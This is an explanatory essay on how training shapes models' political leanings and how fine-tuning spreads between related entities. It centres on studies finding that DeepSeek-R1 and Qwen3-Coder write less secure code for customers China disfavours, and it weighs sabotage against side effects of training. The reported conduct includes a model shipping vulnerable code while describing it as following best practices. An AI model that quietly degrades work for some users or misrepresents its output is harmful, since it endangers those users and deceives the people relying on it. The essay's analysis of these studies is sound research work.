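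Post-training typically starts with supervised fine-tuning on example answers, followed by preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, and then reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. The Allen Institute for AI publishes its OLMo models after each stage, along with much of the data, so outsiders can narrow down where a change occurred. In *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026), one OLMo model acquired a bias toward harmless options at the preference stage, but a sister model that went through the same sequence of stages did not. The first model's preference data ranked chat answers and the second's ranked reasoning, so the content of the data is a likelier cause than the training method.

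Other traits arise at other stages of training. *Value Drifts* (2025) finds that supervised fine-tuning largely sets a model's values, and that the usual preference data change them little because the better and worse answers in each pair express similar values. When the answers' values differed more, preference training could override the earlier ones. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) finds that models' stances on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, closely matched the balance of opinion in the training data (a correlation of 0.88). These stances were already present in most base models and persisted through post-training.

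*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) measured nationality stereotypes at successive stages of training in an OLMo 2 model with one billion parameters. The model preferred the stereotyped version of a sentence in 56 per cent of cases after supervised fine-tuning and 58 per cent after preference training, and reinforcement learning hardly changed this. This is the nearest available measurement of how national leaning changes between stages, but holding stereotypes about nationalities is not the same as taking sides between states. Nobody appears to have put Bladon and Bent's questions to a model at successive stages of training.

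Even a complete series would not show whether anyone chose the leaning because, as Bladon and Bent point out, training for helpfulness, harmlessness or suitable refusals could shift a model's treatment of countries as a side effect. Evidence about the developer's instructions would be more direct. China Media Project's *Tokens of AI Bias* (2026) describes a model that, when asked about China, repeatedly listed a guideline to be positive. When the researchers substituted the United States, Kenya or Belgium, the guideline was to use neutral and objective language. The comparison isolates China well, but the model generated the list, so it may not match the developer's instructions. A model trained on many upbeat answers about China might produce such a guideline even if nobody had written one.

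## Why DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code for Tibet

A model's political leanings may also affect work that calls for no opinion, such as writing software. The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 with weights that anyone can download. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike, reports that the model wrote vulnerable code more often when its instructions mentioned Tibet, the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans.

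### What CrowdStrike tested

The researchers ran the full model, with 671 billion weights, outside DeepSeek's app and online service, so that filters there could not affect the results. They wrote 50 coding tasks in ten security categories, such as databases and cryptography. They kept the tasks the same and varied the system prompt, the standing instruction that comes before a user's request. Each system prompt began "You are a helpful assistant that generates code", and some also named a type of customer, a place or group, or both, as in "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan".

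There were 121 of these configurations, and the model answered each task five times under each one:

$$121 \times 50 \times 5 = 30{,}250$$

That makes 250 answers per configuration. CrowdStrike doesn't list the 121 configurations, but its lists of phrases suggest how it built them. Combining 11 unnamed types of customer (or none) with eight places or groups (or none) gives 108 configurations, and 13 named organisations bring the total to 121. If it did combine them this way, Tibet appeared in 12 configurations and 3,000 answers.

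Another language model judged the security of each answer, scoring it from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A CrowdStrike analyst also scored 85 of the answers, and the judge model was right about whether the code was vulnerable in 91 per cent of cases. CrowdStrike does not say which scores counted as vulnerable.

With no added context, 19 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's answers contained vulnerable code. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, gives 16 per cent for a Western open model. When the code was for "an industrial control system based in Tibet", DeepSeek-R1's rate rose to 27.2 per cent. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50 per cent, though it is nearer 43 per cent, or 8.2 percentage points. CrowdStrike describes the effects of mentioning Falun Gong, the Uyghurs and Tibet as statistically significant, but it names no test and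 gives no p-values, nor does it give rates of vulnerable code for Falun Gong or the Uyghurs.

In one example, the researchers asked the model for code to process PayPal payments for a financial institution in Tibet. The model wrote secret values directly into the code, handled user data insecurely and produced invalid PHP, yet described the code as following PayPal's best practices. When the request didn't mention Tibet, the model wrote a secure version. In another example, the researchers combined several triggers in a request for a Uyghur website. The model built a working site with an admin panel but no login check, so anyone could open the panel. When the researchers repeated the request, every version had severe flaws, and 35 per cent of them stored passwords insecurely.

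The control for the second example was a football fan club's website. CrowdStrike says only that the fan club sites had less severe flaws, although VentureBeat wrote that the flaws disappeared in a neutral version.

DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45 per cent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always accepted such requests. Its visible reasoning sometimes included a remark that the group was sensitive, followed by a plan to focus on the technical question and answer in full, but the model then refused in a single sentence. No outside filter was running, so the refusal must have come from the model's weights.

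### How much of the rise is due to Tibet

The 19 per cent baseline is not a matched control for the Tibetan control system, because that prompt added both a place and a type of customer. A better comparison comes from the *Washington Post*, which reported CrowdStrike's results in September 2025, two months before the company's own report. Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* quotes its figures for industrial control systems:

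| Customer in the prompt | Vulnerable answers |
|---|---|
| None | 19% |
| An industrial control system | 22.8% |
| The same, based in Tibet | 27.2% |
| The same, run by the Islamic State | 42.1% |

If the two reports draw on the same runs, nearly half of the 8.2-point rise came with the control system, and Tibet added only 4.4 points. With 250 answers in each group, the standard error of that difference is

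$$\sqrt{\frac{0.272 \times 0.728}{250} + \frac{0.228 \times 0.772}{250}} \approx 0.039$$

The difference is 1.1 standard errors, and chance would produce a difference at least that large about a quarter of the time. A test that compared answers task by task could be more sensitive. The full 8.2-point difference is 2.2 standard errors, which would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold if this were the only comparison. But CrowdStrike had 120 configurations to compare with the baseline, and about six would pass by chance even if context had no effect.

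Uren suspected that CrowdStrike had picked an especially bad case, since it published no rate for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet in other settings. The claim of significance could still be right. It may rest on all 3,000 answers that mention Tibet, and a difference of 4.4 points in a sample that large would be hard to attribute to chance, but readers can't check this without the pooled rates.

The Islamic State result is much less likely to be due to chance. The model refused 61 per cent of requests for that group, which left about 100 answers out of 250. The 42.1 per cent rate probably covers only those answers, because it does not correspond to a whole number out of 250. Even with that smaller sample, the gap from 22.8 per cent is more than three standard errors. The refusals could still have skewed the rate if the accepted tasks were easier or harder to do securely than the refused ones. This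 problem does not affect the Tibet result, because the model refused outright only for the Islamic State and Falun Gong.

In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, gersonkroiz describes an independent attempt to repeat CrowdStrike's study on the same model, which did not find the effect. gersonkroiz warns that the original report left out many details of the design, and that the people repeating it had no background in security, which may have affected their instructions to the judge model. The failure is therefore weak evidence against the effect, but no published replication on DeepSeek-R1 seems to have succeeded.

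### Sabotage, political training or a distracting detail

If the effect is real, it may be a side effect of DeepSeek training the model to comply with Chinese rules, which require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values" and forbid content that undermines national unity. The model may have learned to associate names like "Falun Gong" with bad things in general, including bad code. CrowdStrike suggests that this could be a case of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow subject makes a model behave badly elsewhere. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause, but thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained its model specifically to write insecure code.

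On this account, the attitude spreads between tasks rather than between entities. The model learns to give approved answers about Tibet and then writes worse software for Tibetans. There is good evidence that DeepSeek's models give approved answers. The US government's standards institute, NIST (2025), found that they repeated inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives four times as often as American reference models did.

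The *Washington Post* listed three other possible explanations. DeepSeek might be sabotaging code on government orders. The training data might contain worse code from places like Tibet than from the United States. Or the model might infer by itself that a rebellious region should get flawed code. A Slashdot commenter suggested instead that a reasoning model wastes reasoning on why an irrelevant detail is in the prompt. In that case, saying that you belong to a film crew might harm the code as much as mentioning Falun Gong.

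Sabotage fits the published results poorly. *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the model wrote its most secure code for American customers, whom a Chinese saboteur would presumably want to target. The model also openly refused almost half of Falun Gong's requests, which a saboteur trying to hide an attack would be unlikely to want. An increase of 4.4 percentage points would be small, at about one more vulnerable answer in 23, although a subtle attack might be deliberately small.

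The reasoning that CrowdStrike quotes from the model includes hesitation about a sensitive group but no plan to write bad code. The lack of a plan is only weak evidence that the flaws were unintentional, because the refusals show that this model's final answer can contradict its reasoning.

Several commentators nevertheless interpreted the finding as evidence of hostile intent. VentureBeat wrote that DeepSeek was "weaponizing" compliance with Chinese rules, and added: "DeepSeek knew. It built it. It shipped it." Its main evidence was that the censorship is in the model's weights and not in an external filter, but an unintended side effect of training would also be in the weights. A policy brief from the Washington think tank FDD (2025) listed the result among threats of "adversarial influence and cyber espionage". Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman, cited it as proof that the Chinese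 Communist Party would use any tool against the United States. Uren considered this reading not entirely justified on technical grounds.

DeepSeek had not answered the *Washington Post*'s questions when the story appeared, and it doesn't seem to have replied publicly since. SecurityWeek's *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems* (2026) reports that China's government objected in October 2026, when the United States told federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, but it was responding to the ban rather than to the *Post*'s story.

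The Islamic State result is the largest in the published data but the least informative about China. OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, lists the group with Falun Gong, Tibet and Taiwan as "disfavored by China", but almost every other government disfavours the Islamic State too. A model could have learned to associate it with harm from ordinary news in any language. If a bad reputation is enough to lower the quality of code, DeepSeek-R1 may have learned the bad reputations of Falun Gong and Tibetan separatism from Chinese web text in pre-training, without any political post-training.

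Western models are hard to use as a control for the Islamic State prompts because they generally refuse to help the group. CrowdStrike should already have control data for Tibet and the Uyghurs, since it gave all 30,250 prompts to each model it tested, but it published the Western models' rates only for prompts without triggers. If those models also wrote less secure code for Tibet, Chinese political training would be an unlikely cause.

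One of CrowdStrike's comparison models counts against the theory that R1 learned from poor Tibetan code in its training data. DeepSeek made this model by training a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama on answers from the full R1, and it showed much the same biases, often more strongly. Meta had done the pre-training, so DeepSeek's own pre-training data could have affected the model only through R1's answers. The result is compatible with political training, whose effects could pass through the same answers, and with distraction, since a smaller model may be easier to distract.

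Distraction could explain why the code for a control system in Tibet was less secure than the code for one with no stated location, and why American customers, the most familiar kind, got the safest code. It explains the Islamic State result less well, because that name is well known and its effect was more than four times as large as Tibet's. The published figures aren't enough to determine whether distraction or political training caused the Tibet result.

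### Tests of later Chinese models

In May 2026 the American consultancy Booz Allen tested a newer DeepSeek model, V4-Pro, with three other Chinese models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Its report, *What's in America's Code?* (2026), compares code written for a US government agency with code written for no stated customer. The vulnerability score of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder was 130 per cent higher for the agency. Of DeepSeek V4-Pro and MiniMax M2.5, one scored 5 per cent higher and the other 20 per cent higher. Kimi K2.5's score did not change, and Claude's was 18 per cent lower.

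This reverses the pattern in DeepSeek-R1, which wrote its safest code for Americans. The result is weak evidence of sabotage. Refusals left only 1,016 of 3,389 runs to score, an average of fewer than eight for each pairing of a model with one of the 27 trigger phrases. The comparison also lacks a matched control, such as the same chart for a Chinese government agency. The company says it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws intentionally, but it recommends banning Chinese models from government work.

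Booz Allen tested suitable controls, including a restaurant, a photographer's portfolio and the Islamic State, but its technical appendix gives no vulnerability rates for them or for Tibet. The appendix quotes V4-Pro's reasoning when the model refused a request for Falun Gong because China bans the group. This later DeepSeek model therefore still makes refusals of this kind, but it is still unknown whether it also writes weaker code for Tibet.

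The best-controlled test is of Qwen3-Coder. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) describes how the security company Hirundo had a 30-billion-parameter version of the model build the same app, which stores users' secrets, many times for different customers. Hirundo then attacked each running app with ready-made exploits, so it didn't need a judge model to decide whether the code looked unsafe. Apps for a US defence contractor were 19 per cent more likely to be hackable than apps for a Chinese one. *中国AlibabaのAI「Qwen3-Coder」、米防衛企業向けと指定すると生成アプリの70％でサイバー攻撃が成立* (三村, 2026) gives the rates as 70 and 59 per cent.

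With 190 apps for each contractor, that gap is about 2.3 standard errors. Both prompts name a defence contractor, so neither the industry nor the mere presence of an irrelevant detail can explain the gap. Unfamiliarity is also an unlikely explanation, because surely more is written in English about American contractors than about Chinese ones. Apps for a Hong Kong democracy group were 28 per cent more likely to let any user read everyone's secrets.

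Hirundo then altered the weights to remove the model's alignment with the Communist Party, and Luria reports that the gaps disappeared. This is the most direct evidence that political training can weaken code, although Hirundo sells the remedy and tested it on Alibaba's model rather than DeepSeek-R1. Removing something unrelated from another copy of the model would show whether any such alteration closes the gap. The tests also cover only one app, and with 190 attempts per customer they could easily miss a gap of a few percentage points.

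If political training caused the gap between contractors, its effects would have spread from the Party's critics to a rival state. Rules about national unity give a developer an obvious reason to train a model on Tibet or Hong Kong, but not on American defence firms. However, as with Qwen's treatment of Japan, Alibaba's training data may have covered the United States directly.

### Which other customers would separate the explanations

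CrowdStrike's list has only one group, the Islamic State, that is widely disliked for reasons unrelated to China, and no obscure but uncontroversial place. A few more names would help, because the explanations make different predictions about them:

| Customer added to the prompt | Sabotage | Political training | Bad reputation | Distraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Faroe Islands | No change | No change | No change | Worse |
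| The Ku Klux Klan | No change | No change | Much worse | Worse |
| A US power company | Worse | Little change | No change | Little change |
| "Xizang" instead of "Tibet" | Same as Tibet | Better than Tibet | Better than Tibet | Same or worse |

Xizang is the Chinese government's preferred name for Tibet. Deliberate sabotage of Tibetan customers would presumably make the code less secure under either name, whereas a political attitude learned by the model should have less effect when the prompt says "Xizang". Qinghai, a neighbouring province with a large Tibetan population, would be a useful control for both names.

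Asking DeepSeek-R1 to write code for the Catalan and Scottish independence movements would test how far the effects of any political training extend. Chinese rules give developers no reason to train a model against either movement, so worse code for these movements would suggest that the model had learned something about separatists in general. Running the same prompts on a Western model would help check whether all models write worse code for separatists.

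Such a study would need about 1,500 answers for each prompt, six times as many as CrowdStrike collected for each configuration, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 22.8 to 27.2 per cent.

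## Why related entities move together inside a model

An edited fact, a taste in music and a national leaning can spread from one entity to another because a model uses the same weights for both. How far they spread depends on how the model represents the entities and on what else the training texts and test questions have in common.

### Entities as vectors

By the middle layers of a model, the vector at the last token of a name represents the whole entity. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) tested this by trying to recover names from single internal vectors, without surrounding text. Some models reproduced the exact name for up to 65 per cent of named entities, compared with 9 per cent for random strings of three tokens.

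Cosine similarity is the usual measure of how alike two vectors are. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. It is based on the dot product, which multiplies the vectors' corresponding numbers and adds up the results.

Which entities end up with similar vectors depends largely on the words that appear near their names. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, worked this out for word embeddings, simple models that learn one fixed vector for each word. If the vectors have enough dimensions, the dot product of two words' vectors is approximately

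$$\log \frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j}$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the probability of finding the two words near each other and $P_i P_j$ is what that probability would be if the words were unrelated. Two names that appear together twice as often as chance would have a dot product of about 0.7. The theory predicts that the vectors for the months of the year form a circle, and the researchers found the same circle in large language models.

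The months still formed a circle in the word embeddings after Karkada and colleagues deleted every sentence that mentioned two different months. The use of many other words varies with the time of year, which was enough to keep the months in order. Similarly, Heineken and Carlsberg could have similar vectors even if no text mentioned both, because both names appear near words like "lager" and "brewery".

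A place's country seems to matter more than its exact location. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) predicted the coordinates of about 39,600 places from fixed word vectors and from language models' internal activity. The word vectors explained 50 to 59 per cent of the variation, compared with about 90 per cent in earlier work with Llama 2. Most of the language models' advantage came from putting places in the right country. Within a country, none of the methods ordered places well. Training about one French town might therefore spread more easily to a distant French town than to a nearby Belgian one.

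Inside a language model, attributes correspond to directions in vector space. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, built 32 axes, such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard, each by averaging the vector differences between ten pairs of opposite words. They measured where 360 words fell along each axis in Llama and Qwen models. These positions correlated with ratings from a survey of 1,750 Americans, with coefficients from just over 0.3 to over 0.8.

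These axes are far from independent. The three most important directions accounted for over 45 per cent of the variation among them in a Llama model with 3 billion weights and over 33 per cent in one with 70 billion. If the axes were at right angles to one another, any three directions could account for only 9 per cent. When Kozlowski and Boutyline pushed a word's vector along one axis, the model's ratings of that word on other axes changed in proportion to the cosine similarity between the axes. Pushing "piano" towards "beautiful", for example, would tend to make the model rate it as softer too. Both the intended effects and the side effects were much smaller in the larger model.

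Training a model about one entity can therefore affect other entities that share an attribute with it, as well as other attributes of the same entity. A possible example of the second effect is CrowdStrike's theory that political disapproval of a group led DeepSeek-R1 to write worse code for that group.

Models also have parts that are specific to one entity. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) matches entities, including the European Union and the White House, to single neurons in a model's first few layers, although it marks the match as trustworthy for only four of six organisations. A developer could in principle change such a part without affecting anything else, but training doesn't do this by default.

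### A small linear example

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a model's approval score for a company is the dot product of the company's vector and the model's weights. The target company's vector is (1, 0), a related company's is (0.8, 0.6) and an unrelated company's is (0, 1). The developer wants to raise the target's score by 1.

The smallest weight change that does this is (1, 0). Gradient descent finds it because each step moves the weights along the target's vector. The neighbour's score rises by 0.8, which is its cosine similarity with the target, and the stranger's score stays the same.

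Suppose the developer also wants the neighbour's score to stay the same. The first weight must still rise by 1, so the second has to fall by 1.33 to cancel the effect on the neighbour ($0.8 \times 1 - 0.6 \times 1.33 \approx 0$). The change is now (1, −1.33), which lowers the stranger's score by 1.33, whereas the original training left that score unchanged.

The protected change is also larger, with a length of 1.67 instead of 1. If the vectors all have length 1 and the neighbour's similarity to the target is $c$, the length needed is

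$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - c^2}}$$

For a neighbour with a similarity of 0.99, that is about 7. Huang and colleagues derive the same kind of limit for the layer that a knowledge editor rewrites. For a weight change of a given size, the largest edit that leaves a neighbour unchanged shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{1 - c^2}$.

Real vectors have thousands of coordinates, and adding even a third to the example can change the result a lot. In the last two rows of this table, the third coordinate is 1 for the companies that have it and 0 for the others.

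| Third coordinate | Change of weights | Target | Neighbour | Stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | +1 | +0.8 | 0 |
| None, but neighbour held fixed | (1, −1.33) | +1 | 0 | −1.33 |
| Only the target has it | (0.5, 0, 0.5) | +1 | +0.4 | 0 |
| All three have it | (0.5, 0, 0.5) | +1 | +0.9 | +0.5 |

A coordinate that only the target has is like a neuron for a single entity. Changing that coordinate alone, by (0, 0, 1), would affect no other company. But gradient descent changes both that coordinate and the shared one, because that makes the total change smaller, so the neighbour still gains 0.4.

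A coordinate shared by all three companies could represent the form of the question or a general tendency to praise. With such a coordinate, even the unrelated company gains 0.5, although it shares nothing else with the target.

### The same calculation in a language model

In a language model, the gradient of each answer replaces the fixed vector. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the formula, which comes from earlier work by Ren and Sutherland. After one training step on a prompt $x$ with answer $y$, the log-probabilities of the next token after another prompt $x'$ change by approximately

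$$-\eta \, \mathcal{A}(x') \, \mathcal{K}(x', x) \, \mathcal{G}(x, y)$$

Here $\eta$ is the size of the step. $\mathcal{G}$ depends on the gap between the model's prediction and the target answer, so a more surprising answer causes a larger change. $\mathcal{A}$ accounts for the constraint that probabilities add up to 1. $\mathcal{K}$ multiplies the gradients for the two prompts together, like the dot product in the example. It compares whole prompts, not only the entities in them. The gradients for "Where does Heineken come from?" and "Where does Maersk come from?" may therefore overlap because they are the same question about different companies, even though a brewer and a shipping company have little in common.

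The formula holds for a single small step, but fine-tuning takes many, and the gradients change along the way, though perhaps not by much. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* finds that the similarity term stays fairly stable during training in a small image-recognition example. For language models, *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) cites evidence that the relative influence of one example on others stays roughly the same during fine-tuning. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) tested 14 language tasks in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* and found that fine-tuning often behaves almost linearly when the task is framed as predicting a missing word.

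The linear example implies that a single training step on Heineken should affect Carlsberg about as much as a single step on Carlsberg affects Heineken, because the dot product is the same in both directions. Hunter and colleagues tested for this symmetry between traits instead of entities. They used the effect of training one trait on another to predict the effect in the opposite direction. The predictions had a correlation of only 0.18 with the results for supervised fine-tuning, and 0.56 for a form of reinforcement learning. Perfect symmetry was unlikely because full training runs also differ in how far the model starts from the wanted answers, but a correlation of 0.18 means that the linear example leaves out a lot.

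### A theorem about unavoidable spillover

Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, prove that under certain conditions fine-tuning has to change a model's outputs elsewhere. They choose a set of test inputs and define spillover as the average squared change in the outputs, so their measure includes drift:

$$\text{Spill} = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_x \left[ \lVert f_{\text{after}}(x) - f_{\text{before}}(x) \rVert^2 \right]$$

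The theorem depends on the directions in which training can move the weights. Each training example has a gradient, and the gradients of all the examples span the fine-tuning tangent space. In the linear example with one target, this space is the line through (1, 0). If the weights stay close to their starting values, nearly all of their movement is in this space.

A step along any of these directions may also change the test outputs. The *tangent-space overlap*, $\gamma$, measures that effect for the direction in which it is weakest:

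$$\gamma^2 = \min_{v} \; \mathbb{E}_x \left[ \lVert J_x v \rVert^2 \right]$$

The minimum is over all directions $v$ of length 1 in the tangent space, and $J_x$ contains the gradients of the model's outputs on a test input $x$. If $\gamma$ is above zero, then every direction available to training also moves the test outputs. The lower bound is

$$\text{Spill} \geq c \left( \frac{\gamma \, \lVert r_0 \rVert}{\alpha \, \sigma_{\max}} \right)^2$$

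where $r_0$ is the initial gap between the model's outputs and the wanted ones on the training examples, and $\sigma_{\max}$ is the most that a step of length 1 can change the training outputs. The scale factor $\alpha$ can be set to 1, and $c$ is a fixed constant.

In the linear example, with the neighbour as the only test input, $\gamma$ is 0.8 and both $r_0$ and $\sigma_{\max}$ are 1. The spillover is half of $0.8^2$, or 0.32. With the stranger as the only test input, $\gamma$ is zero and so is the bound.

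Fine-tuning may have side effects even when the weights stay close to their original values, which many developers try to ensure with a low learning rate, early stopping or a penalty on movement. The theorem shows that for the model to learn the wanted answers at all, its weights must move some minimum distance in the tangent space, and that distance is enough to change the test outputs. A shorter step reduces the spillover only because the model also learns less about the target. In the linear example, half the step raises the target by 0.5 and the neighbour by 0.4, the same ratio as before. The larger change, (1, −1.33), leaves the neighbour unchanged.

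Awasthi and colleagues tested this on small models trained on invented numerical data. They drew two groups of inputs from spaces that shared none, some or all of their directions, fine-tuned on 32 examples from one group and measured the change on the other. In a model with one attention layer, average spillover rose from 0.006 when no directions were shared to 0.149 when all were. A linear model gave almost the same figures. In another test with 100 examples, penalizing weight changes greatly reduced them, but spillover remained large where the overlap was large.

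These results don't apply directly to the Heineken model. The theorem assumes squared loss, whereas language models learn by raising the log-probability of the right token. None of the tests used a language model. The bound concerns only the size of the change, so it can't be used to predict whether a neighbour gains or loses approval.

The most serious limit is the number of examples. Because $\gamma$ is the smallest effect over all the directions that training can use, more examples make it more likely that one of those directions has no effect on the test inputs. In the linear example, suppose we add the neighbour to the training set with the instruction to leave its score alone. The training examples then span the whole plane, including a direction that doesn't move the neighbour, so the bound falls to zero. Contrast examples can escape the theorem in this way. But even cds-jb's 48 documents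 contain thousands of tokens to predict, so the bound may be very weak for realistic training about an entity, with or without contrast examples.

### How well overlap matches spread in real models

Two scores estimate overlap in language models from pairs of facts. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, introduced GradSim, which is the cosine similarity between the gradients of two answers before any edit:

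$$\text{GradSim}(x, y) = \cos\left( \nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_x \mid q_x), \; \nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_y \mid q_y) \right)$$

Here $q_x$ and $a_x$ are a question and answer about the edited fact, and $q_y$ and $a_y$ are a question and answer about a related one. The researchers edited GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B with ROME and MEMIT, then used RippleEdits to test whether implied facts had changed correctly. The correlation between GradSim and success on this test reached 0.85 in the best case. The results formed two clusters, one for edits that worked and one for edits that didn't, so part of the correlation may reflect the difference between the clusters.

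GradSim also helps explain some odd errors. After an edit that made Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, the models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients for the plain and negated statements were very similar, so training on one made the same answer more likely for both. The models also gave "Syria" as the language he speaks. In the bilingual model Baichuan, GradSim between the English and Chinese versions of a fact was close to zero, and edits in one language hardly carried over to the other. This poor transfer may be a weakness of editing or of that model, since claims taught through synthetic documents did carry over to other languages.

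For spillover, the more important test is on facts that should stay the same, and Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation for those. However, they measured whether the related answer became more or less likely, and an overlap between two facts could change it in either direction. Measuring the size of the change, regardless of direction, might detect an effect they missed.

Baser and colleagues used such a measure, called CLaRE, which doesn't require gradients. It compares two facts by computing the cosine similarity between the vectors at the last token of each fact's subject, taken from one middle layer of the unedited model. They tested it on 1,000 pairs, each with one edited and one unedited fact, using three models and five editing methods. The table shows the range of rank correlations across the five methods.

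| Model | Measure of change in the unedited fact | GradSim | CLaRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Log-probability of the answer | 0.53–0.56 | 0.75–0.82 |
| GPT-2 XL | All output scores | 0.54–0.56 | 0.85–0.92 |
| GPT-J | Log-probability of the answer | 0.51–0.60 | 0.80–0.85 |
| GPT-J | All output scores | 0.63–0.69 | 0.86–0.92 |
| Llama 3 8B | Log-probability of the answer | 0.31–0.47 | 0.70–0.80 |
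| Llama 3 8B | All output scores | 0.39–0.47 | 0.80–0.88 |

These correlations are probably higher than they would be for ordinary pairs of facts, because the researchers chose the pairs to cover a wide range of effects, which makes a correlation look stronger. The paper's results for Llama 3 are also inconsistent. The main results give correlations of 0.80 to 0.88, but a comparison of layers that supposedly uses the same pairs gives 0.62 to 0.71 for all output scores.

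CLaRE does better than GradSim, which is surprising because, in theory, gradients are what should matter. The editing methods may explain this. ROME and similar methods don't follow the full gradient, and their effect on a neighbour depends on how similar its key is to the target's. CLaRE measures something close to that similarity. It may lose its advantage for ordinary fine-tuning, which Baser and colleagues did not test.

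Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared keys directly. Editing methods damaged a fact more often when its key was close to the edited fact's key, and most of all when many such facts were crowded together. For facts that ought to change with the edit, moderately close keys went with more successful updates. Very close keys could make updates less successful when the facts needed different new answers, because an editing method can't easily produce different answers for nearly identical keys.

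Facts about different subjects can also have high overlap. In GPT-J, the statement that Kate Winslet is a British citizen had a CLaRE score above 0.7 with 1,257 other facts, out of a collection of 11,427. One cluster contained 1,149 facts about 397 subjects, and 88 per cent of its links joined facts about different subjects.

### Training that pushes every prompt the same way

Sometimes fine-tuning affects all prompts in nearly the same way. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) trained Google's Gemma 3 12B to pick the safer of two options in many invented situations. The model could then describe itself as cautious, although the training data never used such labels. To find out what had changed, the researchers put a LoRA adapter on a single layer and recorded the vector it added to the model's activations at each token.

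The researchers compared 20 tokens from a training example with 20 from a description of the Battle of Trafalgar. The vectors that the adapter added all lay along almost the same line, even though the battle had nothing to do with the training. For the cautious model, the words closest to the added vector included "cautious" and "lowering". When the researchers trained a single vector from scratch and added it to the unchanged model, it worked at least as well as the adapter on most of their tasks. Such a vector is called a steering vector because it steers the model toward a general idea.

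In the linear example, this corresponds to the third coordinate that every company has. It could explain why cds-jb's Amazon model answers "Africa" to questions about the Danube and the Sydney Opera House. One constant push toward "Africa" would be enough to fit the 48 training documents, and nothing in them would penalize it. The finding that narrow fine-tuning leaves readable traces in a model's activity on random text also supports this explanation. However, nobody seems to have looked for a steering vector in cds-jb's adapters. The explanation also fits the Monaco model poorly, since that model hardly ever answers "Spain" for distant places.

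The same study also contains more specific cases. In a version of the City 50337 experiment, the researchers added their trained vector only to the tokens of the city's code name, so prompts without that name were unaffected. In another task, the model had to take risks only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. A constant vector produced even this behavior, apparently because the later layers processed it differently when the trigger was present. Adding a constant vector can therefore have effects that look specific to one entity.

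### Adding new entities to a learned map

A model that has organised entities into a map won't necessarily place a new entity on it. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained small models on seven kinds of geometric problem about 5,075 real cities, such as finding the distance between two cities or the angle formed by three. The training data contained only code numbers and answers, not coordinates. Even so, the cities' vectors in a model trained on all seven tasks formed a recognisable map of the world.

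Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic, called them Atlantis, and taught the model about them through one task at a time. After training on angles, the model could also use the new cities in the other tasks, but after training on distances, it could use them only for distances. Adding distance problems to another task gave worse results than training on that task alone. A probe that could read off the positions of the original cities made errors nearly ten times as large for Atlantis when the training included distances as when it didn't.

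A model that had seen Atlantis from the start placed it correctly, so the location wasn't the problem. Park concludes that distance training stored the new cities in a separate part of the model's vector space. The original map was clear enough when the model answered questions, but gradient descent did not use it when learning from distances. This suggests that one kind of training text could connect a newly founded company to its competitors while another keeps it separate from them. Park doesn't know why distances have this effect, and the models are far smaller than any commercial one.

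The follow-up, Yang and Park's *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026), gives more direct evidence that the map matters. Yang and Park pre-trained 278 such models that differed only in their random starting weights and data order. They then fine-tuned each model on a new angle problem involving four cities, either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, and tested it on problems that mixed the two groups. The models had nearly the same error after pre-training, but their accuracy on the mixed problems ranged from 7 to 50 per cent.

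In a separate experiment, Yang and Park added each city's true coordinates to the model's internal vectors, and average accuracy rose from 17 to 90 per cent. Accuracy stayed at 17 per cent when they shuffled the coordinates, which gave each city a consistent but wrong position. Yang and Park changed the model's internal map and the spread changed too, whereas GradSim and CLaRE are only correlated with spread.

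They also pre-trained models on data that never put an American city and a city from elsewhere in the same problem. These models learned two separate maps, and later fine-tuning on problems that mixed the groups did not join the maps in any of 25 runs. The months kept their circular arrangement without being mentioned together because many other words linked them, but the two groups of cities shared almost nothing except the names of the tasks. A trained attitude should have trouble spreading between entities this isolated from each other, but few entities in ordinary web text are that isolated.

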